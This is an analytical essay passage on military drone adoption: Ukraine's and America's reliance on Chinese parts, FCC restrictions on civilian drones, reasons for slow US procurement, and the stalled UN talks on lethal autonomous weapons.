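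Price is the main obstacle to making drones without Chinese parts. Tollast found that some non-Chinese parts cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones, and Defence24 concludes that drones without Chinese parts are possible but too expensive to mass-produce. Savchii and colleagues write that component makers need large contracts to pay for the capacity they must have to win those contracts. Ukraine offers grants and cheap loans, but its tax and customs rules often favour imported parts.

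This complicates Ruttan's argument that military orders push down prices. Ukraine placed enormous orders for drones, but much of the money for parts went to Chinese factories, which were already cheaper than Ukrainian ones. Wartime demand may therefore have helped Chinese suppliers cut their costs further, making it harder for new Ukrainian suppliers to match them.

The United States has relied more on bans. A 2019 law stops the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras and certain other parts, and the Pentagon keeps a list of approved alternatives. Tollast reports that in mid-2025 the three leading American makers could together produce about 48,000 drones a year, roughly what Ukraine used in a week. The Army's 2026 budget listed a set of six FPVs with a controller and goggles at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. That is much more than Ukrainian FPVs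 cost, though the gap is smaller than it looks because Ukrainian prices often leave out the controller and goggles.

Other governments are changing where they get their drones. Lithuania restricted Chinese drones in 2024, Poland has become the largest importer of Taiwanese ones, and Britain has agreed to produce some models jointly with Ukraine. The Pentagon has chosen two Ukrainian makers for its drone programme, according to Defence24. These steps do not remove the dependence on Chinese magnets. Savchii and colleagues say Ukraine cannot solve that problem alone, since Europe and the United States have it too.

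Russia also depends on China. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said that 70% of the components in Russian drones and missiles are Chinese (RBC-Ukraine, *Chinese components make up 70% of Russian drones and missiles*, 2025). But China has been tightening its controls on sales to Ukraine while more parts flow to Russia.

### When security rules reach civilians

Governments' worries about Chinese drones now affect civilians too. In the United States, companies need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to sell equipment that uses radio. On 17 July 2026 the FCC proposed a ban on importing and marketing previously approved drones and parts from nine companies, including XAG, which makes farm drones. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) says owners could keep flying the drones they already have.

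A second proposal, in August, went further by classifying lidar on foreign drones as "military-grade". Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026) reports that the proposal would affect three DJI consumer models that use lidar to avoid obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *FCC moves to ban LiDAR-equipped foreign drones from US* adds that it could cover drones with thermal cameras and groups of drones that perform light shows.

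Lidar is an odd example of something that only armies need. DARPA's races helped its development, but robotaxi companies and carmakers have since become important customers. Waymo (2026) says that lidar has become much cheaper over the past five years, especially as more consumer cars carry it. Camera drones use it mainly to avoid obstacles.

TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports objections from sheriffs as well as farmers. Most people who answer such consultations have something to lose, so the percentage doesn't measure public opinion. Skydio, DJI's main American rival, would presumably gain customers from the plan, so its unwillingness to endorse it fully is more telling.

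*The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes a broader change from restricting particular suppliers to restricting whole categories of foreign technology. Security fears can therefore slow civilian adoption, the opposite of a spin-off. Nobody has yet measured the effect on American farms or police forces, so its size is unclear. The restrictions might also help domestic makers grow large enough to cut their prices. In the meantime, a farmer whose Chinese drone breaks may have to pay more for a replacement or do without.

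Skydio's trouble with batteries showed that the FCC's concern is real. But that was a risk to supply, and a sales ban immediately reduces the supply of drones.

### What carries over to civilian life

Jets and integrated circuits took years to reach civilian buyers, so it may be too early to expect much civilian use of technology from the war in Ukraine. Demining is the most promising civilian use. Ukraine has large mined areas, and civilian clearance teams also need robots that keep working after damage. But KSE Institute describes demining robots as a small, fast-growing part of the market and firefighting robots as a niche. It presents both as investment opportunities, not as civilian services already working at scale.

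In mine clearing, armies also put speed ahead of thoroughness. The Army's explosive line opens one lane so that troops can get through quickly, and they may accept that it misses a few mines. A farmer needs the whole field cleared, because a single missed mine can kill someone years later. A robot's body and tracks may still suit both jobs.

Farming offers little evidence that civilian drone use is a spin-off of war. DJI claimed in late 2024 that 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide, and farmers adopted them because they were useful. The war may have made drones more expensive for civilians, since farm drones, bombers and interceptors use similar motors. Tollast cites reports that some components had tripled in price by early 2024.

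There is similarly little public evidence that the war has improved civilian inspection, emergency delivery or driver assistance. Remote inspection and delivery by drone existed before 2022. Bringing water to a trench shows that a heavy drone can carry the load, but a hospital would also need permission to fly one over houses. Driver assistance has gained more from cheaper sensors for ordinary cars than from anything at the front.

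People and software move between military and civilian work more easily than finished machines do. Field AI grew out of RACER research at a NASA laboratory, and Overland AI out of work at the University of Washington. DARPA says RACER's software could easily transfer to farming, construction and mining, but names no civilian customer. Mines and farms are still plausible places to start, because their owners can keep bystanders away. Engineers can also retrain perception software, which turns sensor data into a description of what is nearby, to move it between military and civilian uses, and the same chips can run it in a tractor or a tank.

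More expertise in autonomy may be moving in the other direction. The Chatham House report warned in 2018 that it was shifting from military projects to commercial companies, which could leave governments without people who could judge whether their own systems were safe.

Evidence from war that robots are safe around bystanders does not carry over to civilian use. Ukraine's ground robots made roughly 171,000 trips in the first ten months of 2026. If *n* independent trips pass without harm to a bystander, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*, so a harmless record over all those trips would put the limit at one in 57,000 trips. But almost nobody walks near the front. If a robot met a pedestrian on only one trip in 100, there would have been 1,710 encounters, and the limit would be one harmful encounter in 570. A delivery robot that passed 100 pedestrians on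 each trip through a city could then hurt someone about every six trips and still be consistent with the wartime record.

Soldiers also steered the robots on most of those trips, so the record provides even less evidence about the software. A company that wanted to use such a robot for city deliveries would have to collect its safety evidence on city streets, as Waymo did.

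## Why do armies at peace adopt more slowly?

By late August 2026, companies had delivered 13,440 FPV drones to the American military under its main programme for buying them, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Steckler says Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, so that supply would last it about a day and a half. The United States has a far larger defence budget than Ukraine, so a lack of money does not explain the difference.

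The United States was not strictly at peace, since it attacked Iran in February 2026. Instead of contrasting war with peace, it is more useful to compare armies in a long ground war, such as Ukraine's, which lose soldiers to drones every day, with armies that are preparing for such a war or fighting limited ones.

### Who adopted, and when

By 2024 Ukraine and Russia were each adding more than a million drones a year. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to acquire cheap unmanned machines quickly, but two years later it had received only hundreds of them.

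Russia also reached that scale, though it wasn't fighting for its survival, so a large war seems to be enough. Fighting for survival may still speed up adoption. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* that Ukraine is adopting drones faster than its much larger enemy because it has built repair networks, quick software updates and new command arrangements around cheap drones.

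A government at peace can buy drones in bulk, as Britain has. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) cites a British minister who said that deliveries to Ukraine grew from 10,000 drones in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. But Ukraine's army was already using drones, so these deliveries are not evidence that the British Army has changed how it fights.

China does not publish how many small drones its forces buy or use. Taiwan would be a good test of whether a threat alone is enough to drive adoption, because it faces a serious danger of invasion but is not fighting. However, purchase plans do not show whether soldiers in Taiwan or in European armies regularly fly the drones. The detailed comparison is therefore mostly of Ukraine and Russia with the United States.

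### Money and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that an army adopts a new way of fighting quickly if it can afford the cost and make the necessary changes to how it recruits, trains, promotes and commands people. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The army pays less if civilians also buy the technology and share the cost of developing it.

Horowitz expects organisations to find change easier if they experiment a lot and define their purpose broadly. Older organisations find change harder because they have more people whose careers depend on existing methods. In simplified form, the theory makes four predictions.

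| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Almost everyone adopts quickly | Flexible organisations adopt first, even if they are poor |
| High cost | Rich states adopt by buying the equipment | A few rich and flexible states adopt, slowly |

Aircraft carriers are expensive and require much change, and few navies have ever operated them well. Horowitz gives suicide bombing as an example of a method that costs little but requires much change. Some newer militant groups adopted it, while older ones, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

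A single scouting quadcopter belongs in the top left box of the table because a platoon can buy one and learn to fly it in days. Using drones by the thousand belongs in the top right because an army then needs pilots, repair workshops, a steady supply of batteries and a way to stop friendly jammers from interfering with friendly drones, and its commanders have to plan attacks around the drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also describes software that selects targets and directs forces, which Ukraine and Russia have already fielded.

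The theory predicts that armies will buy cheap drones quickly but learn to fight with them slowly, and that extra money won't help a rich army much. An exercise in Germany in April and May 2026 fits this prediction. About 3,500 American soldiers, mostly from an armoured brigade, faced a force that included Ukrainian drone operators. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that the Ukrainians did much better. They had more than four years of combat experience, while the Americans had never faced an enemy that flew drones so persistently. The result is little evidence about the quality of American drones, but it suggests that buying drones is only part of adopting them.

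The theory's weakness is that it can be tested only if somebody measures an army's flexibility beforehand. Otherwise, anyone can explain slow adoption afterwards by saying the army must have been inflexible. Ukraine's army would not have looked especially flexible in 2021. Steckler cites the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, who says that even its senior leaders at first resisted FPVs, and later fibre-optic drones, because they seemed low-tech. They gave way when the alternative was to lose more territory. The theory is therefore compatible with war driving adoption, since war can make an inflexible army change.

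### Eight barriers in the American military

Steckler's study looks inside the organisation, drawing on his own Army service and on interviews with officials, company staff, academics and people with experience in Ukraine. He uses autonomous drones as a case study and sorts the obstacles to adoption into eight groups. His method is good for finding out how programmes go wrong, but it cannot measure how much delay each obstacle causes. The last column of the table summarises what he thinks would happen in a total war with an equal power, such as China.

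| Barrier | American example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the best computers and sensors | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | Aviation officers treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Resistance at first, then change |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices managed one small drone | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Congress kept the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
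| Industry | Few suppliers of non-Chinese parts | More output, but the worst shortages remain |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter needed six years of tests | Faster tests, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | Units got drones without instructions on how to use them | Still difficult |
| Human oversight | Several people must approve an armed flight | Somewhat faster, but commanders keep their authority |

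The cultural example is the most revealing because it began with a wartime success. In Iraq in 2006, an Army unit called Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its commander said success rates rose from 80% when either worked alone to as much as 95% when they worked together. The unit kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned.

From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairings routine with the Shadow, an older scouting drone that could not keep up with an Apache or fly in the same weather. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed, but the Army continued the scheme until 2025, partly because junior officers had no good way to report that it was failing. Steckler's squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, in part for its commitment to the scheme. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre had argued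 against buying more drones, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

This history counts against a simple version of the idea that war drives adoption. Combat produced a good method, but the Army did not spread it, even though American troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. Steckler also points out that soldiers and marines in Iraq waited years for vehicles that could withstand mines, despite urgent requests, and that hundreds died because of the delay. A limited war evidently puts much less pressure on an army's headquarters than on its soldiers in combat.

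Slow testing is harder to judge. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 after an urgent request. It first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to get rid of it in 2024. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned machines from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works for a $500 drone flown by a remote pilot, but it is a poor way to test an expensive aircraft or a drone that chooses its own targets near friendly troops.

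Steckler therefore wants to keep some barriers. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by almost 74%, and he thinks this could slow adoption if soldiers stop trusting new equipment. During the fighting against Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat. The captain may well have been right to wait, since nobody had provided the training or instructions that would have justified more trust.

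### From Replicator to a drone command

The Department of Defense's Replicator program was supposed to deliver "multiple thousands" of machines within 18 to 24 months. *DOD Innovation Fact Sheet August 2024* (2024) said it was on track. By the deadline a year later, only a few hundred had arrived. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine.

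Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed procedure. The programme had no budget of its own, because its leaders wanted to avoid creating a new bureaucracy. It had to take money from the armed services, and therefore use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of its members may not have had the technical knowledge to choose well. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) adds that the chosen drones had persistent technical problems and did not connect easily to the military's command systems.

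The Drone Dominance Program, which the Pentagon started in 2025, instead buys drones through competitions called Gauntlets. Military operators fly the drones that companies bring, and the best performers get orders. The program aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

| Programme | Target | Result |
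|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Multiple thousands by August 2025 | Hundreds |
| Drone Dominance, first round | 30,000 drones in the official forecast | 22,320 on order and 13,440 delivered by 25 August 2026 |
| Drone Dominance, second round | About 60,000 | Winners chosen in September 2026 |
| Drone Dominance, all four rounds | More than 200,000 by 2027 | Two rounds still to come |

The Pentagon said it had bought 30,000 drones in the first round. In June, Breaking Defense (2026) found only 20,000 orders on the programme's website, and the military had accepted 1,040 drones. Orders were still well short of 30,000 in late August. The Pentagon's figure may include orders it had planned but not yet placed.

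The contracts required half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months, the companies had delivered 60% of the drones, and only three of the eleven had finished. Deliveries from three companies were still waiting for inspection, including the full order from one that had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause of the delays is a shortage of parts that satisfy the American ban on Chinese components, especially motors, batteries, chips and sensors.

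The Pentagon expected this shortage and placed large orders partly to give parts makers a reason to expand, which is the role Ruttan thought the military had played for aircraft and semiconductors. Deliveries are late, but five months is too short a time to judge whether this has failed. The orders are small by Ukrainian standards, though. A representative of Skycutter, the British company that won the first Gauntlet, told Axios that the company's Ukrainian partner, SkyFall, makes 123,000 drones a month (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026). If that is right, SkyFall could have built the whole first-round order in less than six days.

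The drones seem to be improving. In the first Gauntlet, 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, about half a year later, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. This comparison may slightly overstate the improvement, because a model may count as a success even if some of its drones crashed on the way. Still, the results suggest that regular competitions can give companies some of the quick feedback that Ukrainian makers get from the front.

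The war with Iran sped up a different kind of purchase, equipment for stopping drones. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reproduces a Pentagon statement that it had spent about $782 million on unmanned and counter-drone equipment for American forces in the Middle East that year. The deliveries included more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, roughly 94% of the total, but only about 1,300 attack drones and 100 unmanned boats. American bases were under drone attack, so this is consistent with fighting mainly speeding up the adoption of whatever counters the most immediate danger.

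Money is no longer the main constraint. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, up from $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief. That is more than it requested for the Marine Corps, though Congress decides how much the group gets. If Horowitz is right, most of this money will buy drones that sit in warehouses unless units also change how they train and fight.

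The Pentagon is trying to make those changes too. The Department of Defense memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put its drone and counter-drone groups under a single manager. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' separate drone efforts (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The next day the Army ordered the creation of its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, 2026).

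*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the joint command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The services were to receive directions on career fields for robotics by 4 December, and the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law.

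The instruction on careers may matter more than the headquarters. The political scientist Stephen Rosen argues that armed forces innovate in peacetime when senior officers create a path to promotion for younger ones who specialise in the new way of fighting. The Army's drone operators are now enlisted soldiers, paid less than its pilots. Centralisation on its own has a mixed record. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, and Steckler reports more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

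Other changes in the Army could slow adoption. In 2025 it gave an airborne battalion in Europe an experimental role to learn from Ukraine's drone war, and it is now ending that role. Daniel Driscoll, the Army secretary who had championed drones, resigned in August 2026. Horowitz warns against reading too much into either event, because the Army's acting chief may simply be undoing a predecessor's decisions. But both events show that peacetime adoption can depend heavily on a few people staying in their jobs.

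### Do some countries buy weapons better?

Ruzic thinks the main problem is how countries buy weapons. He compares three procurement models using data on Russian strikes, Chinese military writing, and American and NATO documents. In his account, Western procurement tries to remove risk before a weapon enters service, which usually takes five to ten years. Russia sends weapons to the front early and improves them there. China combines a large commercial technology industry with state direction. He treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that a country at peace could not copy in full.

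Ruzic's main example is the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Trackers recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, often on guns and radars worth millions, and Russia claimed that 77.7% hit. He wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by their cost per effect. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 munition that destroys one.

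The measure is useful, but the example makes the Lancet look better than it is. At the claimed hit rate, each Lancet hit costs about $39,000, and Russia has less reason to publish misses than hits. A Lancet also needs another drone to find its target, as Ruzic describes. A fair comparison would include part of that drone's cost and count the value of the Reaper's surveillance as well as its attacks.

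A larger problem with the comparison is that Ruzic calls all three models peacetime systems, but his evidence about Russia comes from the war. The Lancet's makers improved it quickly after 2022 because they could see how each version performed in combat. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately because its methods depend on an existential threat, yet Russia's methods may also depend on fighting. We therefore cannot tell whether Russia buys weapons better than the United States or is just learning from a war.

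China could settle whether peace slows adoption, since it has not fought a major war for decades. Ruzic argues that China moves civilian AI into military use through permanent channels, sets technical standards centrally and supports the industry whether or not a war is coming. He admits that he infers this from outside indicators because Chinese institutions are opaque. One is a March 2026 exercise in which unmanned boats coordinated patrols and interceptions off Zhuhai, but it was a demonstration and doesn't show whether Chinese units use such boats regularly.

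The Replicator programme set a two-year deadline for fielding weapons but missed its target by a wide margin, so it is a weak example for Ruzic to cite as proof that the Pentagon can move that fast. He is more convincing when he argues that emergency methods should become permanent, because American institutions have often worked quickly under pressure and then slowed down again.

American drone programmes have usually begun with a military requirement, whereas Ukraine's FPV drones began with soldiers and volunteers who modified what they could buy. The Ukrainian approach produces workable designs quickly, but it depends on users who can tell every week whether a drone works. An army at peace can copy Ukraine's open competition among small firms more easily than it can get such frequent feedback.

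### Threats, lessons, factories and paperwork

Threats can drive adoption without fighting. Britain built a radar-based air defence system before the Second World War began, and the political scientist Barry Posen used that case to argue that a serious threat leads politicians to overrule cautious officers. The Pentagon set Replicator's target after years of worry about China, but did not make the deliveries to meet it. A threat seems to speed adoption most when it is close and makes the need for a particular weapon clear. British leaders in the 1930s feared bombers and needed a way to detect them. A possible war over Taiwan, across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, does not obviously call for FPVs that fly a few miles. Part of the American delay may therefore reflect a reasonable judgement about what the military needs.

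Learning from other people's wars has had clearer effects, although they came slowly. The best example is LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The designers had a proven model to copy, and the Pentagon used a fund it had set up in 2022 for fast purchases. But the Pentagon only began buying FPVs in large numbers after Ukraine had used them by the million.

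The Pentagon signed the LUCAS contract at about the time Replicator was missing its deadline, so the same department can move at very different speeds in peacetime. This suggests that procedure causes much of the delay and that a government can fix some of it without a war. But LUCAS was a small order for a simple aircraft, and a bigger programme would attract more attention from Congress, the services and competing companies.

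Limited industrial capacity best explains the late deliveries in 2026, when the Pentagon had money and signed contracts but companies could not get enough parts. It explains the years before less well, because factories had little reason to expand while the military ordered so few drones. American labour is also expensive. Steckler found that a drone factory in Kyiv paid its average worker $500 a month, while comparable American workers earned more than $5,000.

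Some of the American shortage comes from the decision to refuse Chinese parts, which Ukraine accepts because it needs drones now. The decision makes sense because the United States might have to fight China, and a Chinese embargo at the start of a war would stop production just when the drones were needed. But building drones without Chinese parts is harder, so the difference in output between the two countries overstates the effect of being at peace.

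These explanations are compatible with the view that war drives adoption, because a large war changes several of these conditions at once. It gives politicians a reason to spend, officers a reason to change and manufacturers a reason to expand. In peacetime, reformers have to deal with each condition separately, and progress on one can be wasted if another stays the same. Replicator, for example, had a deadline and support from senior leaders but no budget of its own, and units received its drones with no new doctrine for using them.

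### The case for waiting

Slow adoption is sometimes sensible. The political scientist Matthew Tattar argues that imitation soon erodes a first mover's gains. If so, an army at peace can let others make the early mistakes, then copy what works. Russia and the United States both copied Iran's Shahed drone, and Ukraine soon followed Russia in using fibre-optic drones.

Tattar's argument is stronger for machines than for skills. An engineer can take a captured drone apart, but the Ukrainians' advantage in the German exercise came from years of practice. A side with an early lead can also do lasting damage before the other catches up, as Russia did with fibre-optic drones in Kursk, so an army already at war has reason to hurry. An army at peace loses no land while it waits, but it risks a war starting before it has caught up.

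Drones go out of date quickly, which is the strongest reason to delay large purchases. An army that kept 100,000 drones at $3,000 each and had to replace them every year would spend $300 million a year. A second army might buy only 20,000 a year for training, at $60 million, and pay manufacturers another $100 million a year to keep spare production lines and parts ready. It would spend $140 million a year less than the first.

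If a war then began and both armies used drones at Ukraine's rate of 9,000 a day, the larger stock would last 11 days and the smaller one about two. Both armies would run out long before their factories reached full output if that took 90 days. Even the 200,000 drones that the Pentagon wants would last only about three weeks. The time factories need to expand matters much more than the size of the stock, and the second army could spend some of its savings on helping factories expand faster. An army can also store frames and motors, which change slowly, and fit new radios when it needs them.

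However, this is a reason to delay buying drones, not adopting them. Manufacturers will not keep production lines open without regular orders, and soldiers need drones to practise with. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective, whereas the US Army's new course lasts three weeks. Building new organisations takes even longer. An army that buys 20,000 drones a year and crashes most of them in training may be better prepared than one with 200,000 in storage.

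## Why has wartime use outrun the talks on autonomous weapons?

Armies at peace have adopted drones slowly, and governments have been even slower to agree on rules for the most autonomous ones. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, the year before Ukrainian forces began scouting with drones. In November 2026 they agreed to work for two more years on a text that may not be legally binding.

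The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with 128 parties. The parties add rules for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, in separate agreements called protocols. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 but drafted no rules.

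In November 2023 the parties asked the group to "formulate, by consensus," the elements of an instrument, without deciding beforehand whether it would be legally binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Opening the last session in August 2026, the chair described the task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations transcript, 2026).

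| Year | In Geneva | In war |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Informal expert meetings | Ukrainian forces scout with drones, then drop explosives from them |
| 2016 | The parties create the expert group | Islamic State begins dropping grenades from quadcopters around this time |
| 2020–2021 | A review conference ends with no mandate to negotiate | Azerbaijan uses drones to destroy Armenian air defences and tanks |
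| 2023 | First three-year mandate | Ukraine makes FPVs in volume and starts work on guidance that survives jamming |
| 2024 | The chair circulates a draft text | Ukraine makes about 2.2 million drones |
| 2025 | The chair revises the text | Terminal guidance comes into large-scale use on FPVs |
| 2026 | The parties agree to "elaborate" an instrument | Terminal guidance spreads to longer-range drones |

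The talks move much more slowly than weapons design. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the 2025 annual meeting of the parties lasted 31 minutes. In 2026 the expert group met for two five-day sessions, 26 weeks apart. If designs at the front change about every six weeks, engineers went through about four rounds of changes between those sessions.

### What the draft rules would do

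The chair's draft has two main parts. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law (the laws of war), which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The other would regulate the rest, mainly by requiring human control (enough human judgement over the use of force). A 2025 paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

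Under this approach, a drone whose operator could not predict what it would attack would probably be banned. A drone that spent an hour searching a small area for enemy radars might be lawful if its commander understood how it would behave. The hard cases are in between, and "context-appropriate" is vague enough that people could easily disagree about them.

Some governments as well as campaigners favoured the two-part structure. Australia, Canada, Japan and others submitted draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. By November 2025, some states thought the chair's text was "a sufficient basis" for the group to complete its task, according to their working paper published by the United Nations (2025).

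The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) says the United States and Russia had greatly weakened it. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account of what happened next is the most detailed available.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

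The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The conference was due to end on Friday but ran overnight until just before 5 a.m. on Saturday.

Løvold describes how the proposed task for the next two years changed during the week.

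| When | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

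The majority made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly objected even to the 2 a.m. version, which no longer promised a treaty. Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the final text.

Under the mandate the parties adopted, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties have not decided whether the instrument will ban anything, and any one of them could still block it at the end. The 2028 target is only for a draft, and states would still have to adopt and ratify a binding protocol before it took effect.

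News reports disagree about how bad this is. The parties had previously agreed only to discuss elements of an instrument and have now agreed to draft one, so "collapse", the word used in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026), is too strong. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calls the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But Mills's headline is also too optimistic about 2028, because the mandate doesn't guarantee a treaty then.

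### Who wanted binding rules

Support for a binding instrument was wide. The most common figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes these more loosely than the title does, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them CCW parties. If all 98 were parties, they would make up 77% of CCW parties, but the true share is probably a little lower because the August count included a few non-parties.

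Fewer states backed a fast timetable. In October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Britain did not join them. At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to limit negotiations to one year. Løvold says about a dozen states supported that deadline.

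These governments argue that the laws of war were not written with software that chooses targets in mind, and that rules will be harder to agree on once the weapons are common. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to start by 2026. The president of the Red Cross also called in August for a binding instrument (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

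Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms, with each state applying the laws of war through its own controls. American delegates have argued since 2018 that autonomy could make weapons more precise and so reduce civilian casualties. Israel, which also opposed a timetable for binding rules, made a similar argument in earlier sessions.

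The claim that existing law is enough is partly right, because it is already illegal for an army to release a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But existing law does not specify how closely a commander must supervise software that selects targets, or how long a weapon may search on its own. Two armies could set very different limits and both claim to obey the law.

The positions of China and Ukraine are harder to classify. Neither country belonged to the seven-country group, and ABC News and Løvold don't name either among the states that blocked a stronger mandate. China has said it would accept a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it defined these so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, it could not be switched off, so the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. Ukraine's stated policy is that people keep control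 over final decisions, but it is also trying to automate its drones faster than Russia can.

### Does war itself defeat regulation?

Ukraine's position suggests that the gap exists simply because an army at war cannot risk holding back. Dasdan (2026) develops this idea in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper mostly about working hours and AI development. Dasdan argues that war, working hours and AI development can all involve the same problem, in which each participant gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back.

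Suppose two armies, A and B, each choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that army.

| | B limits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A deploys | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Armies A and B each do better by deploying autonomous weapons, whatever the other does. Both therefore deploy and get a payoff of 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither deployed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an enforceable treaty would help both armies.

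Restraint can sometimes last without an enforcer if the armies expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Each can threaten to deploy permanently once it catches the other cheating. Let *δ* be the weight an army gives to the next round compared with this one, and suppose a cheat gains for *k* rounds before the other side responds. Restraint then pays if

*δ*^*k* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2

*δ* must be at least 0.5 if the other side responds after one round, and at least 0.79 if it responds after three. War makes this condition harder to meet. A government that may lose a city this month gives little weight to next year. An army also can't easily tell from the outside whether a person or a program chose a drone's target, so cheating may stay hidden for a long time. Dasdan expects checking to become harder as drones depend more on software.

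However, Dasdan does not claim that Russia and Ukraine would both gain from a limit, because a limit may favour one side in a war. Ukraine took up FPV drones because it was short of shells, and it values robots partly because it is short of soldiers. If both armies gave up FPV drones and robots, Russia's larger army and its artillery might give it a greater advantage.

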